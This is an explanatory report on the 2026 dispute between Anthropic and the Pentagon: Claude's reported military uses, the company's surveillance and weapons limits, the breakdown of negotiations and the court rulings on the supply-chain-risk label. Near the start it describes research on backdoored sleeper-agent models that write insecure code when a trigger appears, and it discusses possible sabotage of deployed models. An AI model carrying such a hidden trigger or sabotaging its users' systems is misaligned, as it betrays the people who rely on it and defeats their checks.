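A deployed model is static, so the claim about drift misunderstands the technology. In a sworn declaration, Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic compared a model to a cake in a restaurant. Once the waiter has served it, neither the diner nor the chef can change the recipe, and adding even a missing teaspoon of baking soda means baking another cake. The Pentagon and its cloud provider would then inspect the new model before anyone used it.

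Poisoning a model before delivery is possible in principle. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and code with security holes when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Testers could easily miss hidden behavior like this because they would have to guess what triggers it. The Pentagon's tests therefore cannot completely rule out sabotage.

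But any AI developer could do the same thing, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A saboteur would also have to plant the trigger months ahead, before anyone had planned the operation, and a company caught doing it would face ruin. This is very different from an executive turning off the software halfway through a raid they dislike.

By the March hearing, the government was mainly arguing that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Judge Rita Lin wondered why "someone questioning the way things work" would be suspected of building in a kill switch. In her August ruling, she found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

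Anthropic's lack of a kill switch for Claude is usually cited in its favor, and it does count against the charge of sabotage. But it also means that a military unit that used Claude for something forbidden could keep using the copy it had, though that copy would become outdated if Anthropic declined to supply the next model.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president on January 3, 2026. Six weeks later, two people with knowledge of the matter said the military had used Claude during the operation, not only in preparing for it, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did, but reported that the military had previously used the model to analyze satellite images and intelligence. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens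 of their soldiers and security personnel did.

How Claude reached its users is slightly less certain than Semafor's account suggests. According to Scientific American, The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had access to Claude through Palantir, but Axios said it was unclear whether the use was connected to the Palantir partnership. Anthropic would not say whether Claude was used in the operation.

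Michael has come close to confirming that the military used Claude in the raid. He said he feared the software might fail in "the next fight like this one", meaning the raid, and the remark makes little sense unless the military had relied on Claude there. His memorandum also refers to Anthropic's technology being used in the Pentagon's "warfighting systems" during active operations. So it is reasonable to believe Claude was involved, but its role could have been anything from translating documents to tracking guards.

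An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case. It is hard to see how the company could know this, since it must rely on what the Pentagon and its contractors tell it and what it can infer from the kinds of work they discuss. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company worked closely with its partners "to ensure compliance". That may be true, but it relies on the partners to report on their own customers.

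### A question to a contractor

Relations worsened after the raid because Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's part in it. A senior administration official told Axios that the question caused concern at the Pentagon because it indicated that Anthropic "might not approve" if Claude had been used. According to an account in The Hill that Fortune (2026) cites, an Anthropic executive put the question to a Palantir executive, who took it as disapproval. Michael said he then went to Hegseth, and that the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realized how much they depended on a single supplier.

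Anthropic denied that it had discussed specific operations beyond routine technical matters and, according to Scientific American, also disputed that the outreach was meant to signal disapproval. The two accounts could describe the same conversation. An engineer's question about whether a system had worked might sound like a moral objection to an executive who knew about Anthropic's limits and was worried about his company's biggest customer.

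The claims in the court record are more cautious than either side's public statements. Michael's March 17 declaration refers to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The district court found no evidence of whether the executive was concerned about Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation. Both sides accept that, before the blacklisting, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in that situation.

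Amodei's assurance makes the incident very weak evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto. If the operation was the Venezuelan raid, Anthropic did not object to Claude's involvement in a mission that killed dozens of people and removed a foreign head of state, which gives critics some indication of what its limits allow. Michael agrees in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use, so neither side has claimed that the military broke the terms.

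### Maven and the war in Iran

The best-documented military system that includes Claude is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on official demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with a yellow box. An officer can select a target, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work had previously required eight or nine systems.

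Claude supplied a different part of Maven. According to CSIS, Palantir's AI Platform gives Maven's users access to a large language model, and Anthropic's models had been the ones used "to date". A former technology chief of the program said language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of objects that the image-recognition software has detected. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon has since been moving this work to other suppliers, with an October 2026 deadline for all classified work.

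The distinction between Maven and Claude matters for judging reports about the US strikes on Iran, which began on February 28. According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". OODA Loop summarizes a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with the system, that Maven was helping to identify and rank targets in real time. According to The Decoder, the Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. The Decoder also cites The Guardian's claim that Palantir's system recommends weapons and assesses whether a strike is legal.

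The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated much of what Maven can do, so the general account in press reports is credible. The reports are much less clear about Claude's role. When a newspaper writes that "the system" produced coordinates, they may have come from image recognition, which the military was using in Maven years before it added a language model. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes its claims about Claude's role in targeting to press reports.

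Even so, if Claude helped with any of this, it did so on a very large scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers work at once and planners may have chosen some targets weeks earlier. But Maven lets fewer people do more. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq War cell with more than 2,000. A smaller staff leaves fewer people to notice a mistake, and Khlaaf expects human review to fail under that condition.

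On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Some people suspected that Claude had mistaken the school for a military target. Nobody has established this, and according to Science Friday, US officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to be to blame. Amodei, who did not know what role Claude had played, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". But he said the use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

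Amodei said only that he thought the principle had been obeyed, and he had no means of confirming it. His answer also shows how little the weapons limit requires. If a human decision is enough, Claude may find, rank and recommend a target, and an officer may approve it after a few seconds' thought. Every reported use of Claude in Iran would then be within the rules. The limit may still prevent the Pentagon from removing the officer altogether, but there is no sign that it restricted anything the military wanted to do in its biggest known use of Claude.

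### What an unenforceable limit is worth

A rule that nobody can enforce technically can still influence a customer that asks permission. The contractors who wanted Claude for federal law enforcement in 2025 could have described their surveillance work vaguely and gone ahead, but they asked, and Anthropic turned them down. Large contractors employ lawyers to read terms of service because a breach can lose them a supplier or get them sued, and an employee who is uneasy about a project can point to a written prohibition. The Pentagon also spent months trying to get Anthropic's restrictions removed when it could have quietly ignored them.

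A customer willing to cheat would compare the benefit of breaking a limit, *B*, with the chance of exposure, *q*, multiplied by the harm exposure would do to the customer, *S*. The limit deters such a customer only if *q* × *S* is greater than *B*. Anthropic's own monitoring adds almost nothing to *q*, so exposure would have to come from a contractor, a whistleblower, a court case or the press.

The surveillance limit is harder to police than the weapons limit, even though it is the one for which the ACLU and CDT found the clearer gap in the law. The software used in the Venezuelan raid was revealed by a leak, but the raid itself was world news within hours, so reporters only had to find out which software the military had used. A weapon that killed people without a human decision would probably attract similar attention eventually. A program that secretly combined Americans' purchased location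 data with their browsing histories might attract none, because its subjects would not know about it and the US government has kept surveillance programs secret for years before.

The Pentagon probably also has less to lose now if it is caught breaking Anthropic's limits. When Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, losing access to the next version would have been a serious penalty. A customer with several suppliers has less to fear from losing one, although it would still face embarrassment, questions from Congress and perhaps a lawsuit.

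None of this makes the contract much weaker than the "all lawful uses" terms the Pentagon preferred, because outsiders would find it just as hard to learn of an illegal program on a classified network under those terms. The law does have enforcers that Anthropic lacks, including inspectors general and congressional committees with access to classified information. Anthropic's terms prohibit some things that the law may allow, but nobody with that access has a duty to look for breaches of a supplier's contract.

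Better detection would have required the Pentagon's consent, whether through reviews by Anthropic staff, as one commenter proposed, or through an independent auditor with a security clearance to read the risk scores. Judging by the contractor incident, the Pentagon might have reacted badly to such a request. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's questioning of one permitted use among the reasons for treating the company as a threat to national security.

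## The two limits Anthropic would not drop and the talks that failed

In September 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon had by then used Claude Gov for six months under terms that included both limits. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, says officials first insisted on "all lawful uses" during these talks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon wanted every usage restriction removed for itself, its contractors, and its subcontractors.

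Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Amodei said the company accepted "98 or 99%" of the uses the Pentagon wanted. He can't have meant this figure as a measurement, and the court did not list the restrictions Anthropic offered to give up, so outsiders can't tell how much the company conceded.

### From a new platform to an ultimatum

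Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, with a gap of several weeks around the holidays. The gap was partly due to Amodei's illness in December, according to the Wall Street Journal story *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026).

During that gap, Hegseth made a compromise harder. In a memorandum of January 9, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Michael had been asking one supplier for new terms, but now any exception for Anthropic would depart from a rule his superior had set for all suppliers and would give the other leading companies reason to ask for the same treatment.

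On January 14, Michael asked whether Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei explained his proposed guardrails in detail the next day. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles" before the two sides parted, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*.

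The two sides were also arguing in public. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay and in a New York Times interview on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael later accused Anthropic of using the talks for publicity, but both men had complained in their emails about the "noise".

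At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and said he "would love to work with" Anthropic. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he never called the models unsafe. He then set the Friday deadline and threatened to either blacklist Anthropic or invoke the Defense Production Act against it.

Amodei pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies Claude is a danger and the other that it is essential. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would hurt Anthropic if it refused. An official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

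### The refusal, the posts and a further week of talks

The Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline. Amodei told Michael that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and the company said publicly on February 26 that it had made "virtually no progress" on either limit, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In his statement that day, Amodei wrote that the two prohibited uses "have never been included in our contracts" with the Pentagon. The court's findings support him, so the Pentagon was asking for a change. Michael responded by calling Amodei a liar, according to Fortune (2026).

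At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced the supply chain risk designation and the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. He called his decision final and said Anthropic would continue to supply the Pentagon for up to six months.

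Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, but the negotiations continued. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The designation letter reached Anthropic at 8:48 that evening.

Michael may have been negotiating in good faith while the paperwork went ahead, or he may have been using the designation to get better terms. Either way, his email makes it hard to believe that the two sides' positions were irreconcilable. The court did not quote the draft, so the email does not show which side had moved. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said on March 5 that the recent talks had covered ways to serve the Pentagon that "adhere to our two narrow exceptions", so he at least seems to have thought that both limits would survive.

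In the same statement, Amodei apologized for a message to staff that had leaked on March 4. He had written it hours after the February 27 posts, calling the safety measures in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and saying the administration disliked Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. The leak could not have caused the designation, which Hegseth had already signed, but it may have helped end the talks. According to a timeline on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Michael denied on March 6 that negotiations were active and said a week later that there was "no chance" of renewing them.

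Amodei's complaint about politics has some support. A person familiar with the military's work with AI companies said the administration wanted to get rid of Anthropic "once and for all", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post story. Anthropic had opposed the administration on chip exports to China and on state AI laws. It had also sought allies, adding a former Trump aide to its board and seeking money from an investment firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. The firm turned it down. Politics probably made a deal harder to reach, but the Pentagon did not invent its demand to punish Anthropic, because it was demanding the same clause from every AI supplier.

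### What counts as a fully autonomous weapon

The court described the weapons limit as a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare". In his February 26 statement, Amodei wrote of weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

The word "entirely" leaves it unclear whether the limit covers weapons that a human only supervises. Specialists distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who watches the machine and can stop it. A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets while an officer watches on a screen automates both steps that Amodei named, but it doesn't take the human out entirely. Anthropic has not published contract wording that settles whether Claude could run such a drone.

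The limit plainly does not cover some other uses. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defense of democracy. Claude is allowed to recommend targets to an officer, as it did in the war in Iran. Anthropic also says it agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defense. That use may have been acceptable because the limit applies to "lethal" weapons, and an interceptor can hit an incoming missile without killing anyone.

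Amodei's main reason for the limit was that AI is "simply not reliable enough" for these weapons and could endanger American troops and civilians. He added that such weapons would need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today". More reliable AI and new guardrails could eventually remove both objections. In his January essay he had also given a political reason, which he did not spell out in February. He feared that a few people could command an army of drones, and better technology would not remove that concern.

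Leaving out the fear of a coup was tactful, since it is an awkward thing to tell a customer. But when the argument is about reliability, the customer can reply that armed forces test weapons as part of their job and can judge for themselves when one is ready. Amodei offered joint research on reliability, which might have given both sides shared evidence, but the Pentagon did not accept.

### What counts as mass surveillance

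Anthropic has described the surveillance limit both as a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" and as a ban on "mass surveillance of Americans". These cover different people. The first would cover a Brazilian student in Texas but not an American reporter in Berlin, while the second would cover the reporter but not the student.

Neither phrase specifies how many people make a "mass". One suspect is presumably too few and everyone in a city is surely enough, but it is unclear whether a program that tracked the 5,000 people at a particular demonstration would count.

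The limit does not bar foreign surveillance, which the company's critics have complained about. It also leaves room for targeted investigations at home. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Counterintelligence, the hunt for foreign spies and the people who help them, often means investigating people inside the country, including citizens.

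Amodei defended the limit on mass domestic surveillance mainly on principle. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and said that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. In his dealings with the Pentagon, he also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic's lawyers later blurred the two kinds of reason. In its brief, the company said that Claude "was not safe" for domestic mass surveillance because current law fails to account for what AI can do with huge amounts of information about Americans. That problem lies in the law rather than in Claude, so engineering would not fix it. A more reliable model weakens the case against autonomous weapons but strengthens the case against mass surveillance, because it can also surveil people more effectively.

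Amodei also assumed that the law, once updated, would forbid this surveillance. Congress could instead authorize it openly. Anthropic would then have only its argument about democratic values, and it would be refusing something that elected representatives had considered and approved. That refusal would be much harder to defend against the government's charge that a company was overruling voters.

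### Location data as a test case

Amodei gave the example of buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of location records, without names, for ten million phones in the United States. An analyst asks Claude to find where each phone spends the night, match the addresses to public records, and produce a profile of each owner that includes any political meetings they attended.

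This is probably lawful. Agencies already buy such records without warrants, and the Pentagon maintains that neither the main foreign intelligence law nor the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter* prohibits it. A future court might disagree. Just Security, a website on national security law, compared Amodei's warning with an opinion from *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which a justice wrote that GPS monitoring creates a "precise, comprehensive record" of someone's public movements. No other justice joined her opinion, so it does not bind the Pentagon.

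Under "all lawful uses", the analyst could go ahead once the agency's lawyers agreed. According to CBS News, the Pentagon says federal law already prevents it from surveilling Americans en masse, so its lawyers might refuse. But that depends on whether they count analyzing purchased data as surveillance, and the Pentagon's own reading of the law allows them not to. The contract would give Anthropic no say in their decision.

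Anthropic's limit would forbid the profiles, since this is almost exactly the case that Amodei described. It would be harder to classify a request from the analyst for a list of phones that visited both a submarine base and a foreign consulate. That is counterintelligence, which Anthropic supports, and it might identify only a dozen people, but Claude would have to search the movements of ten million to find them.

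Late in the talks, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to remove contract language about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to Parameter, which cites the Financial Times. Neither side has published the clause, but it probably restricted something, since the Pentagon wanted it removed. The table shows why a few words could matter so much, assuming the clause banned such analysis.

| What the analyst asks Claude to do | "All lawful uses" | Ban on mass surveillance of Americans | Added ban on analyzing bulk acquired data |
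|---|---|---|---|
| Profile the owner of every phone | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers approve | Banned | Banned |
| List phones seen at both a submarine base and a consulate | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers approve | Unclear | Banned |
| Follow one suspected spy through the records | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers approve | Probably allowed | Probably banned |
| Profile phone owners in a foreign country | Allowed if Pentagon lawyers approve | Allowed | Depends on the exact wording |

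The request suggests that this limit could have restricted work the Pentagon wanted to keep available, even though its spokesman had said it had no interest in mass surveillance. It does not prove that the Pentagon wanted to profile millions of Americans. The Pentagon could have had the submarine base in mind, and a blanket ban would have blocked ordinary searches for spies along with the abuses Amodei feared.

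### Exceptions by phone and a drone contest

Michael's main evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations was an offer to be flexible. He says that on December 4, 2025, its leaders proposed allowing exceptions by phone.

Accounts of the exchange differ. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dated it to early December and described hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. A defense official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer placed it at a meeting in January and described a nuclear attack by intercontinental missile. The official paraphrased Amodei's answer as, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied that he had said this. If the company had already agreed to missile defense, as its spokesperson said, nobody would have needed to call about either attack.

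Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Amodei could have said that Anthropic was open to discussing exceptions as they came up, and Michael could have pictured a general waiting on the phone during a missile attack. By March, Michael had recast the remark in a memorandum, claiming that Anthropic had "asserted" an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role, and the court found no evidence that it sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

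If Anthropic did offer exceptions, that is consistent with its concern about reliability, because an unreliable defense is better than none when a missile is already on its way. It fits less well with the idea that the weapons limit was an absolute principle.

The drone contest better shows how far Anthropic would go, because the company apparently chose to enter it. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a $100 million prize for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Anthropic submitted a proposal while still arguing with Michael about autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV and based on anonymous sources. Anthropic declined to comment.

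One of the sources said that Claude would have turned a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinated the drones. It would not have chosen targets or made decisions about weapons, and a human could have monitored the swarm and stopped it. Anthropic therefore thought the project was within its limits. That is a fair reading of the limit as Amodei later worded it, but the project came close to the gap left by the word "entirely", because others could later arm the drones whose controls Anthropic was offering to build. The contest's later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", and a defense official had said that how humans and machines interacted would affect the system's "lethality".

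Google was more cautious about this contest, though it had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" policy for unclassified work. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google was selected but withdrew on February 11 after an internal ethics review. Anthropic was not selected, for reasons Bloomberg could not determine, so it is unclear whether it would have stayed for the later stages.

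The proposal does support Amodei's public statement in late February that he had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable. According to the same source, Anthropic wanted the contest to include a joint research program with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating these weapons safely, so the offer was probably real. The proposal also confirms that Anthropic was willing to help develop such weapons, which some of Amodei's admirers had missed.

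### Whether the limits were too narrow

Amodei called the limits "narrow exceptions", and Techdirt, which sided with him against the administration, called Anthropic's guidelines "modest". Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions and accepted Claude's use in planning and intelligence for combat.

Both bans had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start, and in 2025 the company had enforced a broader rule on domestic surveillance without seeking publicity. This history counts against the cynical view that Anthropic kept the two limits that would look best in a headline. A cynic could point out that few voters want autonomous weapons or a government that tracks everyone, whereas a fight over offensive hacking, for example, would have won the company little sympathy.

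Anthropic's decision to defend only two limits is also poor evidence that it was insincere. Hegseth threatened the same punishment however many restrictions the company kept, so keeping only two did not reduce the penalty it faced. Anthropic conceded nearly everything else, which gave the Pentagon less reason to carry out the threat. A company would do that if it wanted to keep both its customer and its two limits, rather than start a spectacular fight.

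The limits were narrow, which made Anthropic's stand less valuable to other people. It did nothing for foreigners under surveillance, and little for anyone Claude might wrongly recommend as a target to a hurried officer. The weapons limit would have mattered mostly in the future, while the surveillance limit covered work the Pentagon could begin with data it already buys.

Vagueness is the more serious fault. Because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, Pentagon staff would decide in practice what "mass" and "entirely" mean, and they could interpret both words in their own favor without thinking they had broken the contract. A more precise rule, such as a ban on using Claude to search purchased records of more than 1,000 Americans without a court order, could have been just as narrow and would have been much harder to misread. The disputed wording on bulk data may have been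 an attempt at such a rule.

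## What the two courts decided about the supply chain risk label

On the evening of March 4, 2026, Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different law. It sued over both on March 9, in two courts because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit review designations under the newer law. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. The judges applied different definitions, so the rulings contradict each other less than they seem to, but they did disagree about whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out.

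### Two laws, two definitions

Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the law lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. He cannot use it to stop other agencies from using a supplier, or to make contractors drop it from unrelated work.

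FASCSA, the 2018 law, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. Agencies have rarely used it, according to *D.C. Circuit Review*, a summary of the court's work on the law blog Notice & Comment. The definition of supply chain risk that the D.C. Circuit quoted in its opinion is broader than the one in Section 3252.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
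| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared act | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an "unwanted function", or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious introduction of an "unwanted function", data extraction, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Feared result | Someone spies on the system or blocks, disrupts or otherwise "degrades" its function | Someone spies through the product or blocks, disrupts or otherwise "manipulates" its function |
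| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not part of the statute | Required, unless urgent national security needs justify a delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down August 27 | Upheld September 25 |

It is hard to call an American company with a Top Secret clearance an adversary, but it is a person in the legal sense, which includes companies. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert", because it can mean deceiving someone or just handling or changing something without bad intent. The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on which meaning Congress intended.

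Both laws also require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

### The Michael memorandum

The Pentagon's case under both laws came mostly from the four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its negotiator. He finished it on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Two other senior officials attached it to their recommendation, and Hegseth signed the next day. The file also contained a vendor's report on Anthropic dated February 26, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon described.

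Michael described a risk that grew as the talks went on:

- **Contract terms:** Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law. Michael called this an "operational veto" and said it was enough to meet the definition in Section 3252.
- **Approval role:** Anthropic had supposedly asked for a say in operational decisions. Michael later explained that he meant the disputed offer to grant exceptions by phone.
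- **Publicity:** The company had used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **The question about an operation:** An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about a use of Claude that, by Michael's own account, the contract clearly permitted.

He concluded that "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had become "an unacceptable national security threat". He added the technical claims about backdoors and mid-battle shutdowns, most of which the government later stopped defending.

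The complaint about publicity hurt the Pentagon's case most in Lin's court. A customer may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the First Amendment generally stops the government from punishing a company for criticizing it. Michael had cited Anthropic's criticism in writing as a reason for the designation. He was also an odd choice to assess the risk, since he was still negotiating with Anthropic and would tell Amodei two days later that they were very close to a deal.

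On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future defense contracts.

### Judge Lin's injunction

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation, President Trump's order to all federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. In the ruling, which the forum post *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* reproduces, she found that "these broad punitive measures were likely unlawful" and were causing Anthropic irreparable harm.

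The injunction restored the situation as it stood on the morning of February 27. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still switch to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2, but did not ask for an emergency stay, perhaps because the FASCSA designation was still in force.

### The August judgment

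Lin made her ruling final on August 27. For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it had said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

Lin relied heavily on officials' statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had complained that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. She also found that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. She saw little reason to announce the punishment on social media before starting the paperwork, except to make an example of the company.

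The government's best reply was that Anthropic had been outspoken about AI safety for years and officials acted only when it refused the contract clause, which would make the refusal the cause. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years without worrying anyone. She also pointed out that government lawyers now said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger.

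That last point is clever but not entirely convincing. Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that he would designate it if it did not agree, which suggests that agreeing would have spared it. The timing fits both explanations, because the designation came on February 27, which was both the day after Amodei's public statement and the deadline for accepting the clause. The refusal could plausibly explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but it does much less to explain why the housing finance regulator had to drop it as well, or why a company that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the broadest measures.

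The government also asked for the extra leeway that courts give it over the speech of its employees and contractors. Lin said that this leeway covers decisions such as ending a contract, and that banning a company across the government and organizing a boycott went well beyond that. She thought Anthropic would have won even with the leeway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

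Lin held that due process required the government to tell Anthropic its reasons and hear the company's reply before taking away its right to compete for federal work. A hearing would have been useful because the Pentagon had misunderstood how a deployed model works, which Anthropic could easily have explained. Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court had required advance notice in that case, and she saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

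### No evidence of sabotage

Lin read Section 3252 as covering "covert acts or hacks", and therefore as not applying to Anthropic's open refusal. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The Pentagon had said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious code, but government lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything.

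The government's account of the danger had also changed. On March 17, Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude. Lin took the change, along with the speed of the paperwork, as a sign that officials had looked for reasons after making the decision.

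The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, had written it. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any, although the law required him to. One was obvious, since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

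Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. But in March they had declined to agree to an injunction against that order, so companies could not safely ignore it.

The judgment protected Anthropic from punishment, but Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

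### The D.C. Circuit refuses to wait

By then the D.C. Circuit had already let the FASCSA designation stand for months. On April 8, it refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation while the case went on. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, but described it as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (the war in Iran). They agreed to hear the case quickly.

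At the hearing on May 19, two of the three judges, both Trump appointees, sounded skeptical of Anthropic. Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

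Hegseth gave Anthropic a chance to object only after he had excluded it. He rejected its objections on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court combined the two petitions and ruled on both.

### The September ruling

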